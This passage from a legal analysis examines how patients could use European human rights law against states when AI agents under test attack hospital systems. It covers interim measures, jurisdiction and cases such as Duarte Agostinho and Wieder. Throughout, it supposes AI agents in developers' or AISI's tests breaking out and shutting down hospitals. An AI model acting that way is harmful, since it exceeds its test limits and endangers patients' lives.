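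Almost all of these orders stop a government from deporting or extraditing someone. In those cases the state is about to put the person in danger and can avoid the harm by waiting. Very few concern other threats to life. In 2014 the Court told France not to withdraw artificial feeding from Vincent Lambert, a patient with severe brain damage, while it examined his parents' complaint. In 2017 it asked Britain to keep treating Charlie Gard, a terminally ill baby, for several days. In 2021 it told Russia to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny because of the risk to his life. Russia refused, and he died in prison three years later.

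To get an interim measure, the patient would need more precise evidence about timing than the Osman test requires. A test planned for Monday, together with a flaw that let agents in last time, would be strong evidence, but a flaw that a criminal might find at some point would probably not be enough.

The order would also be addressed to the state, so the Court could not tell a company in California to cancel the test. It could tell France to disconnect the laboratory system or transfer patients who needed urgent blood tests. A French emergency judge could order the same over the weekend and would know more about the hospital, so the patient would normally have to apply to that judge first. An interim measure would come too late for the parent, unless another child in the family is using the same chatbot and is in danger. The citizen could not show that harm to him was imminent. A campaign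 group could help a patient make the request, but a request on behalf of the public would face the same objection as a full application.

### Which state to sue

States owe Convention rights to people within their jurisdiction, which usually means people on their territory. A patient in Lyon could complain against France even if the attack on her hospital began in California, because she and the hospital are in France. She would argue that France had failed to protect her, not that the United States had let a company run a dangerous test.

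She could not sue the United States in Strasbourg, because it is not a party to the Convention. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects the right to life, but has not accepted the separate procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. China has not ratified the covenant. People can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States, but the Commission can only make recommendations. For most foreign victims, suing the company in an American court is more realistic, as the Habib family from Lebanon has done.

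A state that hosts a developer, as Britain hosts Google DeepMind and France hosts Mistral AI, can inspect the company and stop its tests. If a system developed in London endangered a patient in Leeds, Britain would be responsible both as her home state and as the host, but if it endangered a patient in Madrid, her claim against Britain would probably fail.

The obstacle to claims by people abroad is *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on the same day in 2024 as *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Six young people in Portugal complained that greenhouse gases from 33 countries were endangering their lives and health. They argued that each country had jurisdiction over them because its control over emissions gave it control over their interests. The Court replied that jurisdiction abroad normally depends on control over a territory or a person.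 It said a test based on control over someone's interests would leave states unable to predict whom they owed duties to, and could make them answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. It therefore rejected the complaint against the other 32 countries, and it rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not used the Portuguese courts first.

The patient in Madrid could try to distinguish her case by pointing out that no single country's emissions cause a heatwave, whereas one test on one company's computers might have shut down her hospital, and Britain could have stopped it. This answers the Court's worry about unlimited liability fairly well, but not the more basic objection that Britain controls neither Madrid nor the patient.

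A patient in Spain would have a better argument if the British government had run the test itself. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Court held Britain responsible for intercepting the messages of people living abroad, because the interception took place in Britain. If an agent in one of AISI's own tests had disabled her hospital, she could argue that a British public body had caused the harm from Britain. The comparison is imperfect because her injury would have happened in Spain.

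Other human rights bodies have gone further than Strasbourg. The UN Human Rights Committee says that a state's duty extends to people abroad when its activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" way, and that states should prevent companies on their territory from causing such harm. It has applied this approach to Italy in a case about migrants who drowned outside Italian waters. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states must prevent significant environmental damage "within or outside their territory", and that people abroad can fall within the jurisdiction of the state where the damage originates. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted a similar principle for children harmed by another country's emissions, although it rejected the complaint because the children had not gone to the national courts.

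These views do not bind the European Court of Human Rights, but they offer another route against some of its member states. France accepts individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, but Britain does not. If AI agents that a French company was testing in Paris shut down a hospital in Leeds, and French officials had known for weeks that the hospital was exposed, a patient's claim against France at the European Court would probably fail. She could still complain to the Committee after trying the French courts. A patient in Lyon could not bring the equivalent complaint against Britain if a British company's agents shut down a hospital there.
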